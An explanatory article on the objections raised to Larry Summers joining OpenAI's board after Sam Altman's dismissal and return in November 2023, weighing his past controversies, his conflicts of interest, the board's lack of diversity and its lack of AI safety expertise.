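# Criticism of Larry Summers's appointment to the OpenAI board

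## How did Larry Summers come to join OpenAI's board?

Larry Summers, an American economist, sat on the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from November 2023 until he resigned in November 2025. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Altman returned after days of bargaining, under a settlement that created a new board of three: Bret Taylor as chair, Summers, and Adam D'Angelo, the only director who stayed on. Critics objected to Summers's record in government and at Harvard, to the all-male board, and to his lack of expertise in AI safety, the study and practice of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. His defenders saw him as an independent figure whom both sides of the dispute could accept.

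Summers, born in 1954, became a tenured professor at Harvard at 28. He was chief economist of the World Bank from 1991 to 1993 and then spent eight years in Bill Clinton's Treasury, the last eighteen months as secretary. He was president of Harvard from 2001 to 2006, and in 2009 and 2010 he directed Barack Obama's National Economic Council, the White House office that coordinates economic policy. Disputes from several of these jobs came up again in 2023.

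He also worked in business. The hedge fund D. E. Shaw paid him $5.2 million in 2008 for working one day a week, according to Axios' *Who is Larry Summers, the controversial pick to join OpenAI's board*. When he joined OpenAI, he was already a director of the payments company Block, the property technology firm Doma and the software company Skillsoft. Confino (2023) noted in *Larry Summers, who more and more thinks 'ChatGPT is coming for the cognitive class'* that he had advised Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in OpenAI, since 2011. His public comments about AI were mostly about work. He expected ChatGPT to take over diagnosis from doctors before it took over patient care from nurses.

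### A nonprofit in charge of a company

Elon Musk, Altman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and nine others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that would build AI for the benefit of all humanity. Its charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The directors' job was to hold the organisation to its mission. In 2019 Altman set up a for-profit subsidiary, which could take outside money and pay investors a capped return. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and had committed $13 billion by late 2023.

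The nonprofit kept control of the subsidiary, so the nonprofit's directors could hire and fire the chief executive of one of the world's most valuable start-ups. Their duty was to the mission, not to the investors. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it had approval rights over what a 2019 OpenAI memo called "Major Decisions", such as mergers and changes of structure, according to court documents that the technology news site GeekWire examined.

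OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any director without warning. By the autumn of 2023 three departures had cut the board from nine people to six, so four votes were enough. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair, worked at the company. The outside directors were D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a director of strategy at a Georgetown University research centre; and Tasha McCauley, a scientist at the RAND Corporation. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. For months before the board dismissed Altman, he and some of his fellow directors had disagreed over whom to appoint to the three empty seats.

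### Five days in November

Much of what is known about the crisis comes from a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 25 people, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. According to the article, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever had come to believe that Altman was dishonest with them. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes one of their grievances. It reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one.

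The four voted on 16 November and told Altman at noon the next day. Their public statement said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company within hours. On a call with about 15 executives that afternoon, they said that Altman had lied to the board but that they could not elaborate for legal reasons. The executives demanded that the board resign. When the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, protested that directors could not have a duty to let the company die, Toner answered that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". This was a defensible reading of a nonprofit director's duties, but it did nothing to win over the staff.

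Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked for reasons. He phoned D'Angelo to ask whether anything nefarious had happened, and D'Angelo said no. Nadella told a jury in 2026 that he never got clear answers from the directors, and he feared that employees would leave en masse, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

By the morning of 18 November, D'Angelo and McCauley had phoned Altman to ask him to help steady the company. The directors were now willing to consider his return if the board gained new members who could control him. They favoured Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, who soon had everyone's approval and helped the two sides negotiate. Altman's camp set a deadline of 10 a.m. on 19 November for the board to resign. Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) reported in *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches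 impasse* that the directors had agreed in principle to step down but had not done so, and that Nadella was leading the talks. Altman's side proposed Penny Pritzker, Obama's former commerce secretary, and Diane Greene, a founder of the software company VMware, among others, but the directors would not agree. The two sides also argued over whether Altman should regain his board seat and whether a law firm should review his leadership.

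That evening the directors gave up on a deal and named Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Just before midnight Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new laboratory at Microsoft. By the next morning more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might join the two men there unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed it.

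Each side could block the outcome the other wanted, but neither wanted to carry out its threat. Nobody could force the directors to resign, but Altman and the staff could leave them running a company with no employees. Microsoft estimated that taking in OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25 billion, and Nadella said in a deposition that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing". The directors would have had no laboratory left to pursue their mission. They would not give Altman's allies control of the board, and he would not return under people who might dismiss him again the next month. The two sides therefore had to agree on who would serve. Everyone already accepted Taylor, and D'Angelo could stay to provide continuity with the old board. They still needed at least one more person whom neither side saw as the other's ally.

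### The board texts of 21 November

Text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives partly show how Summers came to join the board. They became public as exhibits in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying the nonprofit mission and Microsoft of helping them. Lawyers first released the messages with most of the candidates' names hidden, and a fuller version followed in May 2026, when Nadella testified. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims, so the trial ended on 18 May 2026 without a decision on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

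On the morning of 21 November, Altman wrote to Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that he had "a positive update, ish". He thought a board of five was within reach. Nadella asked whether it was "still the plan" for the board to be Summers, one other person "and you three". Altman replied that Summers was confirmed and the other places were open.

The executives then discussed candidates, whose names GeekWire published from the fuller version. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Greene, whom Altman's camp had proposed two days earlier. He suggested Bing Gordon, a video game industry veteran, until Nadella pointed out Gordon's long connection with Amazon. Nadella testified that he had opposed both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI; Greene had run Google's cloud business. Nadella's own suggestions were Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former head of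 the Gates Foundation, and Ursula Burns, the former head of Xerox. Scott approved of Belinda Johnson, once chief operating officer of Airbnb, and listed half a dozen more, including Jeff Weiner, who had run LinkedIn, and Amy Rao, a co-chair of Human Rights Watch. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, recommended Anne Sweeney, formerly of Disney, and Leslie Kilgore, formerly of Netflix. Scott also offered himself, not very seriously, and Nadella gave that a thumbs down.

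None of these people joined the board that week, though Desmond-Hellmann became a director in March 2024. Altman went back to the group and proposed a smaller board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Altman would be chief executive without a board seat, and Taylor would be in charge of the investigation into Altman's dismissal.

Smith did not like the idea. "Your future would be decided by Larry," he wrote, calling Summers smart "but so mercurial" and the proposition too risky. The size of the board explains some of his worry. On a board of five, Summers would have had one vote among several, and "you three" suggests that Altman expected a vote of his own. On a board of three, Summers would have the deciding vote if the other two members disagreed about Altman. One of them had already voted to dismiss him, and the other had been the choice of both Altman and the outgoing directors.

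Altman did not defend Summers's temperament. He wrote that he would accept the arrangement given his conversations with Summers and the state of things, and went on: "it's bullshit but i want to save this". Could the others live with it? Nadella answered with a question of his own, "Can I call Larry tonight?", and Altman sent him the number. Smith's later messages were friendly, and he did not press the point again in the thread as GeekWire reported it. (The published clock times are hard to reconcile. GeekWire places the three-person proposal in the evening but Altman's closing message of thanks at 2:38 p.m.)

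Summers spent part of that day on the phone at his home near Boston. According to the Times account in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, D'Angelo, Altman, Nadella and others questioned him about AI and management, and he questioned them about the turmoil. He wanted to be sure he could act as a broker. His arrival also persuaded Altman to drop his demand for a board seat and agree to an independent investigation. In return, Altman got his job back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Microsoft later got a non-voting observer.

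OpenAI announced the agreement late that night in California, when it was already 22 November on the East Coast. *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) reported that the company called the three directors a "new initial board". They were to appoint up to six more directors and commission the investigation, according to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet*. Summers would therefore help choose the people who governed OpenAI after the crisis and help judge what had caused it.

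### Who proposed Summers, and why?

The texts show that Altman had talked to Summers, presented him to Microsoft as someone he would accept, and asked Microsoft's leaders for their view before the deal closed. Summers was fairly clearly not Microsoft's candidate, since the only substantial comment on him from a Microsoft executive was an objection, and Altman went ahead anyway.

How much power Microsoft had over the rest of the list is disputed. Musk's lawyers treated the thread as proof of the company's influence over a board on which it had no seat, and GeekWire called that influence "something closer to a shadow veto". According to GeekWire's report from the courtroom, Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Both descriptions can be true, because a director was free to disregard Nadella's view of Greene, but Altman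 had little reason to fight for a candidate his largest investor opposed. Musk's side also selected the exhibits to support its case, so they are only a partial record.

Nobody in the published messages says who first thought of Summers. The Times reports that D'Angelo suggested him to Altman in a conversation on 21 November, and that Altman "liked the idea". This is plausible, since the outgoing directors had turned down the names from Altman's camp and needed a candidate of their own whom he could not easily refuse. The messages fit this account less well. Nadella's "still the plan" implies that Summers's name had been circulating for a while before it came up in the thread, though D'Angelo and Altman may have spoken before Nadella wrote. The comment "it's bullshit" also seems hard to reconcile with Altman liking the idea.

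That second conflict may be smaller than it looks. Altman was reacting to a package in which he would lose his board seat and submit to an investigation while D'Angelo stayed on as a director, so he could have been content with Summers and furious about the rest. He was also writing to allies who had just told him the plan was too risky, which gave him a reason to sound reluctant. The Times account of who made the suggestion is the best available, and nothing in the texts directly contradicts it, but it relies on unnamed sources.

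The reasons for choosing him are no better documented. Metz (2025), in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*, attributed his nomination to his connections on Wall Street and in Washington. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested had a background in safety. Nadella replied that safety had not been the problem and that the board needed "the right sort of maturity", but he was explaining his own list, which did not include Summers. Confino, writing the day after the deal, called Summers the "surprise addition" and said he was not an obvious choice for the leading company in AI. When Axios asked Summers, he declined to say why he had joined, how long he meant to stay or what he hoped to achieve.

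## Which parts of Summers's record did critics object to?

Critics responded as soon as OpenAI announced the new board. Jeff Hauser, who runs the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group, set out the longest list of charges in its 22 November press release, *Larry Summers' Ascent to OpenAI Board is Awful News for Humanity* (2023). The economist and journalist Nomi Prins attacked the appointment on social media, and the progressive news site Common Dreams reported both criticisms. Axios's profile of Summers listed old controversies along with the views of his admirers. On LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about losing control of advanced AI, commenters argued over whether someone with his record belonged on OpenAI's board.

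Hauser and Prins criticised Summers from the left, and Hauser's group had published attacks on him earlier that year. Much of their criticism would have applied to any prominent job he took, so each charge counts against this appointment only if it relates specifically to OpenAI.

### The 2005 speech on women in science

On 14 January 2005 Summers, then president of Harvard, spoke to about 50 people at a private conference on diversity in science and engineering. He had told the organiser that he would rather make "some attempts at provocation" than describe Harvard's policies. According to the transcript, *Remarks at NBER Conference on Diversifying the Science & Engineering Workforce* (Summers, 2005), he offered three explanations for the shortage of women in tenured science posts at top universities. He thought the most important was that fewer women than men wanted jobs that demand near-total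 commitment. He ranked a difference in the "availability of aptitude at the high end" second, and socialisation and discrimination last.

The aptitude claim concerned the spread of ability, not the average. If men and women have the same mean score but men's scores vary more, there will be more men at both the top and the bottom, and the imbalance will grow towards the extremes. Summers started from test results for the top 5% of American pupils in their last year of school. He assumed that group had one girl for every two boys, and calculated from this that the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was about 20% larger for males than for females. He then extrapolated to three and a half or four standard deviations above the mean, where he placed physicists at leading universities, and estimated five men for every woman at that level.

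Summers's calculation can be reproduced with two bell curves that share a mean. If the spread is 20% larger for men, the ratio of men to women is about 2 to 1 among people at least two female standard deviations above the mean, nearly 5 to 1 at three and more than 13 to 1 at four. The result therefore depends heavily on how rare a talent the job requires and on whether the curves keep their shape far beyond the data. Summers called his calculation "very crude" and said it was surely wrong in "twenty different ways".

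The critics' summaries of the speech were shorter, and some were less accurate. Axios specified that Summers was talking about people with the greatest aptitude. Hauser wrote that Summers had questioned whether "nontrivial numbers" of women were as good as men at high-end mathematics, but even with five men to every woman, one in six of these people would be a woman. Prins called the speech a "disgusting tirade" and said Summers seemed to believe it rested on research in behavioural genetics. "Tirade" is a poor description of a long and heavily hedged talk. The claim about genetics has some basis, because Summers told a questioner that the field had traced many supposed effects of socialisation to "more intrinsic human nature", and that this should affect how people thought about other cases.

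The psychologist Steven Pinker defended Summers that spring in a debate with his Harvard colleague Elizabeth Spelke, *The Science of Gender and Science* (Pinker and Spelke, 2005). The two disagreed about the evidence. Pinker also said that people who accused Summers of writing off half of the country's brightest minds were "statistically illiterate", since a claim about extremes implies nothing about most men or most women.

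Even read accurately, the speech leaves Summers open to criticism. He described socialisation and continuing discrimination as "lesser factors" while leading a university whose arts and sciences faculty had made only 4 of its 32 tenured job offers to women the year before. Hauser claimed that Harvard's hiring reflected Summers's views. Women's share of offers had fallen since Summers took office, but he had called the figure unacceptable, and the fall alone does not establish the cause.

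Within days, Summers apologised in *Letter from President Summers on women and science* for not weighing his comments more carefully and denied believing that girls are "intellectually less able than boys". He told professors that he had made "a serious mistake in speaking in the way I did", according to Harvard University's *Opening remarks at the February 15 FAS faculty meeting*. Two days later he released the transcript, which generally matched earlier accounts, according to Seward's *Summers Releases Transcript of Remarks on Women in Science*. He conceded much more in the accompanying letter, Harvard University's *Letter to the Faculty Regarding NBER Remarks* (2005), writing that he had "substantially understated" the effects of socialisation and discrimination and that his remarks about variability "went beyond what the research has established". Hauser, Prins and Axios all left out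 this concession. The faculty still passed a motion of no confidence in March, by 218 votes to 185, and he announced his resignation the following February after several other disputes.

Later research supported part of what he said. Swarthmore College's *What Larry Summers Said—and Didn't Say* describes a 2008 study by the psychologist Janet Hyde of state mathematics tests in American schools. Hyde found no meaningful difference in average scores, but boys' scores were 11 to 21% more variable, and boys outnumbered girls two to one in the top percentile. But among Asian American pupils in Minnesota, slightly more girls than boys scored in the top percentile, which is hard to reconcile with an innate cause. Hyde also pointed out that with a two-to-one ratio, a job requiring top-percentile mathematics would be expected to attract about 33% women, but women made up only about 15% of engineering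 doctoral students.

Comparisons between countries cast more doubt on an innate cause. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Hyde and Janet Mertz found that girls' scores vary as much as boys' in some countries, and that girls do better among top scorers in countries where women have more equal opportunities. Physics Today's *New study reexamines math gender gap* (2011) reported that Mertz and Jonathan Kane also pointed to culture after analysing scores from 86 countries. Spelke's review of the research, *Sex Differences in Intrinsic Aptitude for Mathematics and Science?*, rejects the variability explanation.

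*Gender differences in individual variation in academic grades* (O'Dea, Lagisz and colleagues, 2018) compared the grades of 1.6 million students. Girls' grades varied less than boys', but the difference was smaller in science and mathematics (7.6%) than in other subjects (13.3%), the reverse of what the variability hypothesis predicts. In the study's simulations, the top 10% of a science class had equal numbers of girls and boys. The study could not rule out a gap among the exceptionally talented, the only group Summers was talking about. Male scores do seem to vary more in many populations, but there is only weak evidence that this is innate or that it explains most of the shortage of women in science.

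Hauser linked the speech to OpenAI by asking whether its all-male leadership would rein in Summers's "sexist impulses" or let its AI reflect them. This link is weak, because a single director has little say over what a language model learns. The speech is more relevant to the initial board's duty to recruit more directors, because Summers had told the conference that he doubted universities were overlooking large numbers of qualified people. He also said, however, that the habit of choosing people like oneself "absolutely, vigorously needs to be combated".

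### The toxic waste memo

In December 1991, when Summers was chief economist of the World Bank, a memo went out under his name that called the economic logic of "dumping a load of toxic waste in the lowest wage country" impeccable. It measured the cost of illness from pollution by the earnings that sick people lose, so pollution would cost least in the poorest countries, where earnings are lowest. The memo also described thinly populated African countries as "vastly underpolluted". After someone leaked it to the press, critics called for his resignation.

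Axios described the toxic waste memo as written by Summers. In 1992 he told The Harvard Crimson, "I wrote the memo seeking to clarify ideas, using irony", and added that he did not favour judging the value of a life by what a person would earn. But according to Harvard Magazine's *Toxic Memo* (2001), Lant Pritchett, a young economist on his staff, wrote it as part of a seven-page critique of a draft World Bank report on trade, which claimed that free trade would bring environmental benefits to developing countries. Pritchett doubted the data and added an "ironic aside": if moving pollution to poor countries raised the world's total welfare, the bank ought to endorse that too. Summers signed the critique, but Pritchett doubts that he read the environmental section. Pritchett says that somebody then took the waste passage out of context and put it under the critique's heading to make a one-page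 policy proposal.

Pritchett's account is probably right about the authorship, since he gained nothing by claiming such a notorious text. He says he urged Summers to name him, but Summers refused because he took responsibility for whatever he signed. If so, Summers's statement to the Crimson was untrue, though it protected a junior colleague. The claim that the text was doctored relies on Pritchett's word. Summers later said that the basic sentiment was "obviously all wrong".

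The objection has some force even if the memo was ironic. Left Business Observer, a newsletter critical of the World Bank, accepted that Pritchett was the author but still thought the memo revealed how elite economists reason. A LessWrong commenter made a similar argument about OpenAI, saying that anyone who finds that logic impeccable puts efficiency ahead of human welfare and should not be near the development of AGI. Others replied that the passage mocked the bank's optimism about trade, and criticised the commenter for judging a memo without reading it. After reading the published excerpt, the commenter decided that it was weak evidence either way and made Summers only slightly less suitable. That assessment seems about right, since Summers probably did not write the passage and may not have read it.

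### Derivatives and the burden of proof

As deputy Treasury secretary in 1998, Summers opposed new rules for privately traded derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a pool of mortgages. That May, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US regulator led by Brooksley Born, had asked for comments on how to oversee the derivatives that banks traded privately. Summers told Congress in July that the parties were mostly sophisticated institutions that could protect themselves, and that those who wanted more regulation "must bear the burden of demonstrating that need".

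Axios noted that unregulated derivatives later played a central part in the 2008 financial crisis. Prins gave Summers "the top spot of those responsible" for the crisis and called him "a dustbin for deregulation and recklessness". The ranking is hard to defend, because the Treasury secretary, Robert Rubin, and the Federal Reserve chair, Alan Greenspan, also opposed regulating derivatives, and the crisis had other causes. But Summers's opposition is documented, and Bill Clinton said in 2010 that the advice had been wrong.

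Critics took this as a sign of how he would approach AI. They suggested to Common Dreams that AI guardrails serving the public instead of corporate profits would be less likely with Summers on the board. The analogy is reasonable. In 1998 he argued that the parties to a contract could look after themselves, which left out anyone else who might suffer if the market failed. People who worry about AI accidents are thinking of similar bystanders. He also placed the burden of proof on those who wanted rules, whereas a cautious director would expect a developer to show that a system is safe before releasing it.

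His defenders on LessWrong answered that he had favoured deregulation three decades earlier and had since changed. They cited his support for a higher minimum wage, higher taxes on the rich and an end to the carried interest loophole, a tax break for investment fund managers. One of them pointed out that closing the loophole would hurt the venture capital business Summers worked in. This is decent evidence that he would back policies that cost his associates money, but it isn't evidence about how he would approach regulating dangerous products.

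Summers's 2009 remarks are a better reply. After the government rescued the insurer AIG from huge losses on derivatives, he called the lack of regulation at the company "outrageous" and quoted Keynes on changing one's opinion when circumstances change. He had evidently learned from the crash, but people who fear an AI catastrophe want directors who will act before one happens.

### Companies and cryptocurrency

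Hauser complained of an "overwhelming number of corporate entanglements" and asked whether Harvard would keep up "the expensive pretense" that Summers was an active member of the university. Besides the directorships and hedge fund work described above, Axios listed paid consulting for Citigroup and the exchange operator Nasdaq, $2.8 million in speaking fees, and advisory roles at several start-ups. In 2013, when Obama was considering Summers for chair of the Federal Reserve, senators of both parties had made a similar complaint about his income from banks and hedge funds, and he withdrew from consideration.

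Criticism of Summers's cryptocurrency record centred on Digital Currency Group, a company he advised. He had praised its founder, Barry Silbert, and his team for "building an important platform with great potential" to spread the technology. Axios noted that he said this before Silbert and the company were charged with defrauding more than 230,000 investors of over $1 billion. Hauser called Summers a prominent advocate of cryptocurrency for nearly a decade and asked whether AI would be "another fad that enables scams". None of this implicates Summers in the alleged fraud, but it does suggest that he lent his reputation to a business without examining it closely enough, which is a fair worry about any outside director.

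Summers's role as an adviser to Andreessen Horowitz matters more, although Hauser's press release did not mention it. As an investor in OpenAI, the firm stood to gain from profits that a director might have to sacrifice for the mission. A director with such a tie usually discloses it and stays out of decisions that affect the investor, which on a board of three would have left two people to decide.

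### Inflation forecasts

Common Dreams cited Summers's "incorrect predictions about the trajectory and stubbornness of inflation", and Hauser accused him of "inflation hysteria". These criticisms conflate two forecasts that had different results.

In early 2021 Summers called Joe Biden's $1.9 trillion stimulus the "least responsible" economic policy in 40 years and warned that it could overheat the economy. Many other Democratic economists gave no such warning, and many economists and officials expected any rise in prices to be small or brief. Annual inflation passed 9% in the summer of 2022. Economists still dispute how much of that came from the stimulus and how much from disrupted supply and the war in Ukraine.

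His later forecast was less accurate. In January 2023 he said on Bloomberg television that "there's going to need to be increases in unemployment to contain inflation". The New Civil Rights Movement's *Larry Summers, Who Called For Unemployment Increase To Fight Inflation, Joins OpenAI* connected this to jobs that companies were already cutting because of AI. It also noted that the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, had said something similar, but that Summers drew more anger because he was speaking from a tropical beach. By the time he joined OpenAI, inflation had roughly halved, to a little over 3%. Unemployment had risen, as he had predicted, but only by about half a percentage point, without the large job losses that his critics thought he was prescribing.

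Hauser also quoted a colleague, Henry Burke, who said Summers habitually gave events a one-in-three chance so that he could claim to be right whatever happened. Hauser joked that he expected Summers to announce a two-in-three chance that AI would not destroy humanity. But a single outcome can rarely refute a probability. Testing such a forecaster requires collecting all his one-in-three predictions and checking whether about a third came true, and Hauser offered no such count. He also accused Summers of "an excessive amount of confidence", which is hard to reconcile with a complaint about hedging. Axios gave a more concrete example of poor judgment under uncertainty, the interest-rate bets that cost Harvard $1 billion.

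### Jeffrey Epstein, as critics raised him in 2023

The Axios profile gave one sentence to Summers's association with Jeffrey Epstein, which later ended his time at OpenAI, and Hauser's press release did not mention it. Axios wrote that Summers was reportedly friendly with Epstein, a convicted sex offender, and appeared in the flight logs of Epstein's private jet. Records from the 2021 trial of Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell listed at least four flights, one while Summers was at the Treasury and at least three while he was president of Harvard. Epstein pledged at least $25 million to Harvard during Summers's presidency. The emails that led Summers to leave the board, as Metz reported in November 2025, were not yet public at the time.

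On LessWrong, one commenter cited Summers's association with Epstein and the waste memo as the main reasons to doubt that he thought all people deserved fair treatment. Another replied that the association was bad but did not define someone who had done many different things. A third worried that Summers had a poor record of spotting and removing untrustworthy people.

That worry fits another episode at Harvard. The US government sued the economist Andrei Shleifer, a close friend of Summers, for investing in Russia while advising its government on privatisation. Harvard paid $26.5 million to settle its part of the case in 2005, and Shleifer kept his professorship. Summers had recused himself but had continued to support Shleifer.

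### Fitness to oversee an AI developer

The doubt about Summers's judgment of people concerned a central part of the job, since the initial board had to pick new directors and decide how far to trust Altman. His tie to Andreessen Horowitz also mattered because it was a conflict of interest. His stance on derivatives was the best available evidence of how he thought about new and poorly understood risks. But it was 25 years old and he had partly changed his mind, so it justified close questioning more than rejection.

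Critics' objections to the waste memo and to Summers's enthusiasm for cryptocurrency, like Hauser's complaint about Clinton-era trade policy, were mostly about politics or reputation. His inflation forecasts could be cited for or against him. The 2005 speech was poor evidence that he would build prejudice into software, but better evidence that he would speculate confidently about subjects outside his field, such as AI.

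Summers's temperament was the most ambiguous part of his record. Axios recirculated a passage in which the journalist John Cassidy listed people Summers considered intellectually beneath him, including most of Obama's cabinet and 90% of the Harvard faculty. Someone with that attitude might dismiss warnings from OpenAI's safety researchers, but he might also be hard for a persuasive chief executive to charm. Henry Kissinger once suggested giving Summers a White House post in which he would shoot down bad ideas.

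## Did the new board lack diversity and AI safety expertise?

Many people objected less to Summers himself than to the initial board as a whole. Toner and McCauley, the only women on the previous board, had left. The new board's three members were all white men, and none had worked in AI safety. Critics often made both complaints together, but the two need different evidence because a board could have either diversity or AI safety expertise without the other.

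### Three white men

Emily Bell, founding director of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, wrote on X that humanity's future would be "in the most ethical of man hands". Ashley Mayer, who runs the venture capital firm Coalition Operators, was glad for OpenAI's employees but thought it "very 2023" that "our happy ending is three white men on a board" meant to make AI benefit everyone. Adamczyk and Abrams (2023) collected these reactions in *Sam Altman is back at OpenAI. Where are the women?* and added that men also held the company's top two jobs. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had served as interim chief executive for two days before the old board replaced her with Shear.

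Nothing suggests that Toner and McCauley lost their seats because they were women, and Sutskever, who had also voted to dismiss Altman, left with them. But the board texts show that Microsoft's executives discussed at least seven women with Altman on 21 November before he came back with a proposal for three men, so the people who made the deal could not blame a shortage of female candidates. All-male boards are also not the norm among AI companies as well funded as OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested far more than $100 million. Two years later, Fortune (2025) reported that 32% of AI companies with more than $100 million in funding had all-male boards, compared with 62% of those with $50 million to $99 million.

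Critics connected the board's make-up to OpenAI's stated mission. Thorbecke wrote for CNN in *OpenAI’s technology is upending our everyday lives* that people inside and outside the industry were asking how such a narrow group could ensure that AI "benefits all of humanity". She also mentioned Summers's 2005 speech. Margaret Mitchell, who founded Google's Ethical AI team, told her that the mission sounded like a "White savior complex", and suggested giving a seat to a working artist, because AI tools threatened artists' livelihoods. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to track harms from AI, said that AI systems were already determining who gets a job, a mortgage or medical insurance. She wanted the people overseeing these systems to reflect the communities they affect.

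Congressional Black Caucus members Emanuel Cleaver and Barbara Lee wrote to Altman and the board in mid-December, arguing that the industry's lack of diversity was linked to bias in its products. They asked OpenAI to move "expeditiously" to add directors, including experts with a "perspective from the African American community", according to People of Color in Tech's *OpenAI Responds To Congressional Black Caucus’ Call For Board Diversity* (2024). In a passage that TheHub.news published, they told the company that its next choices would show whether it was sincere about its diversity commitments.

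The link to biased software is the weakest part of the case. Thorbecke explained that language models pick up prejudice from the human writing they learn from. Directors don't choose that writing, and OpenAI's models had also produced biased answers while two women sat on the board. Buolamwini herself warned that a seat without decision-making power is "window dressing". A better argument is that directors decide which risks to question the chief executive about, and three wealthy American men may well overlook harms that mostly fall on other people.

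### The "initial" board and its successors

OpenAI replied that the board was only a first step, but gave no timetable. On 30 November (UTC), Taylor (2023) posted that the directors were working on "a qualified and diverse board". In the company's announcement that week, Altman gave the three men the "extremely important task of building out a board of diverse perspectives", and VentureBeat reported that many people found this ironic. When CNN asked about the criticism, Taylor said that he, Summers and D'Angelo "strongly believe diversity is essential".

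Altman and Taylor replied to the two lawmakers in January 2024, saying that a diverse board was a top priority and that a search firm was helping to find candidates. They did not directly address the request for Black voices on the board. Cleaver welcomed the search firm but told TechCrunch that he had looked for a sign the company was trying to reach across ethnic, racial and gender barriers and "did not find that".

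Fortune (2023) also warned that OpenAI might have trouble recruiting the board members it needed, because several top women in AI had told WIRED they would not join the board if asked.

On 8 March 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced three new directors, all women. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician, had led product development at the biotechnology company Genentech before running the University of California, San Francisco, and then the Gates Foundation. Nicole Seligman had been general counsel of Sony and, earlier, a lawyer for Bill and Hillary Clinton. Fidji Simo was chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart and had run the Facebook app. Altman rejoined at the same time, so women held three of the seven seats.

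So Taylor kept his promise about women in less than four months, and women held a larger share of the seats than on the six-person board before the crisis. The lawmakers' more specific request took until January 2025, when OpenAI (2025) added Adebayo Ogunlesi, a Nigerian-born financier who runs the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners. The women who turned WIRED down may also have had a valid concern that the March appointments did not address, since none of the three new directors was an AI researcher.

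The increase in women on the board did not last. Simo became OpenAI's chief executive of applications in 2025 and is no longer a director. OpenAI's *Our structure* listed eight directors in mid-2026, of whom only Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman were women, and the company has since announced three more directors, all men. Unless someone has left, women now hold two of eleven seats, a smaller share than the two of six they held before the November 2023 crisis. Any critics who assumed the initial board was final were too quick, but they had reason to doubt how much OpenAI would care about including women once the publicity faded.

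### What Summers had said about AI

Musk had little patience with the debate about women on the board. In a post that Adamczyk and Abrams quoted, he wrote that OpenAI needed directors "who deeply understand AI and will stand up to Sam". The initial board did not clearly meet that standard either. D'Angelo and Taylor had run technology companies, while Summers was an economist whose few comments on AI had mostly been about work.

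Bloomberg's *Larry Summers Jumps to Center of AI Stage With OpenAI Board Seat* (2023) gathered those comments. In 2018 Steven Mnuchin, then Treasury secretary, claimed that AI was at least half a century away from taking Americans' jobs. Summers disagreed in the Washington Post, writing that "the robots are coming". In December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, he said it could be "the most important general purpose technology since the wheel or fire". The following April he predicted that it would change financial traders' work before salespeople's.

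These remarks show that he took the technology seriously earlier than many people in public life, but none of them deals with accidents, misuse or the loss of human control. The only catastrophe he mentioned was economic. He warned in 2018 that it would follow if the United States lost its lead in biotechnology and AI to China. A director who believes this is likely to see delay itself as a danger, whereas safety researchers often want a developer to be willing to wait.

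Professional board advisers noticed the gap too, as MacLellan (2023) reported in *3 problems with the new OpenAI board*. Greg Lau, who leads the board advisory practice at RSR Partners, expected Summers and Taylor to "bring a sense of order" but said the board also needed people with deep knowledge of AI and the debate about where it was going. Patricia Lenkov, head of the recruitment firm Agility Executive Search, wanted legal and cybersecurity knowledge, more governance experience and directors from other parts of the world. She also thought three people were too few to guard against groupthink, whatever their backgrounds.

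Their advice was about running a company well, and it did not always call for closer oversight. Lenkov said the directors should declare their "unequivocal support for Sam Altman" so that employees could get back to work. This was odd advice for a board that had just agreed to commission an investigation into his dismissal. Lau, however, asked the directors to get clear answers from Altman about his plans and policies, and wanted Altman to treat them as a "true partner".

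Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, described the crisis as a fight between people who saw AI as a profitable new tool and people who saw it as something like an alien life form that might kill everyone. "Team Capitalism won. Team Leviathan lost," he wrote in a column available in full as Portside's *A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now*. He called Summers "the Ur-capitalist" and noted his belief that technological change is a "net good" for society. Roose said the expanded board might include people from the AI safety movement, but he predicted that they would have no veto and could not bring the company down overnight, as the old board nearly had.

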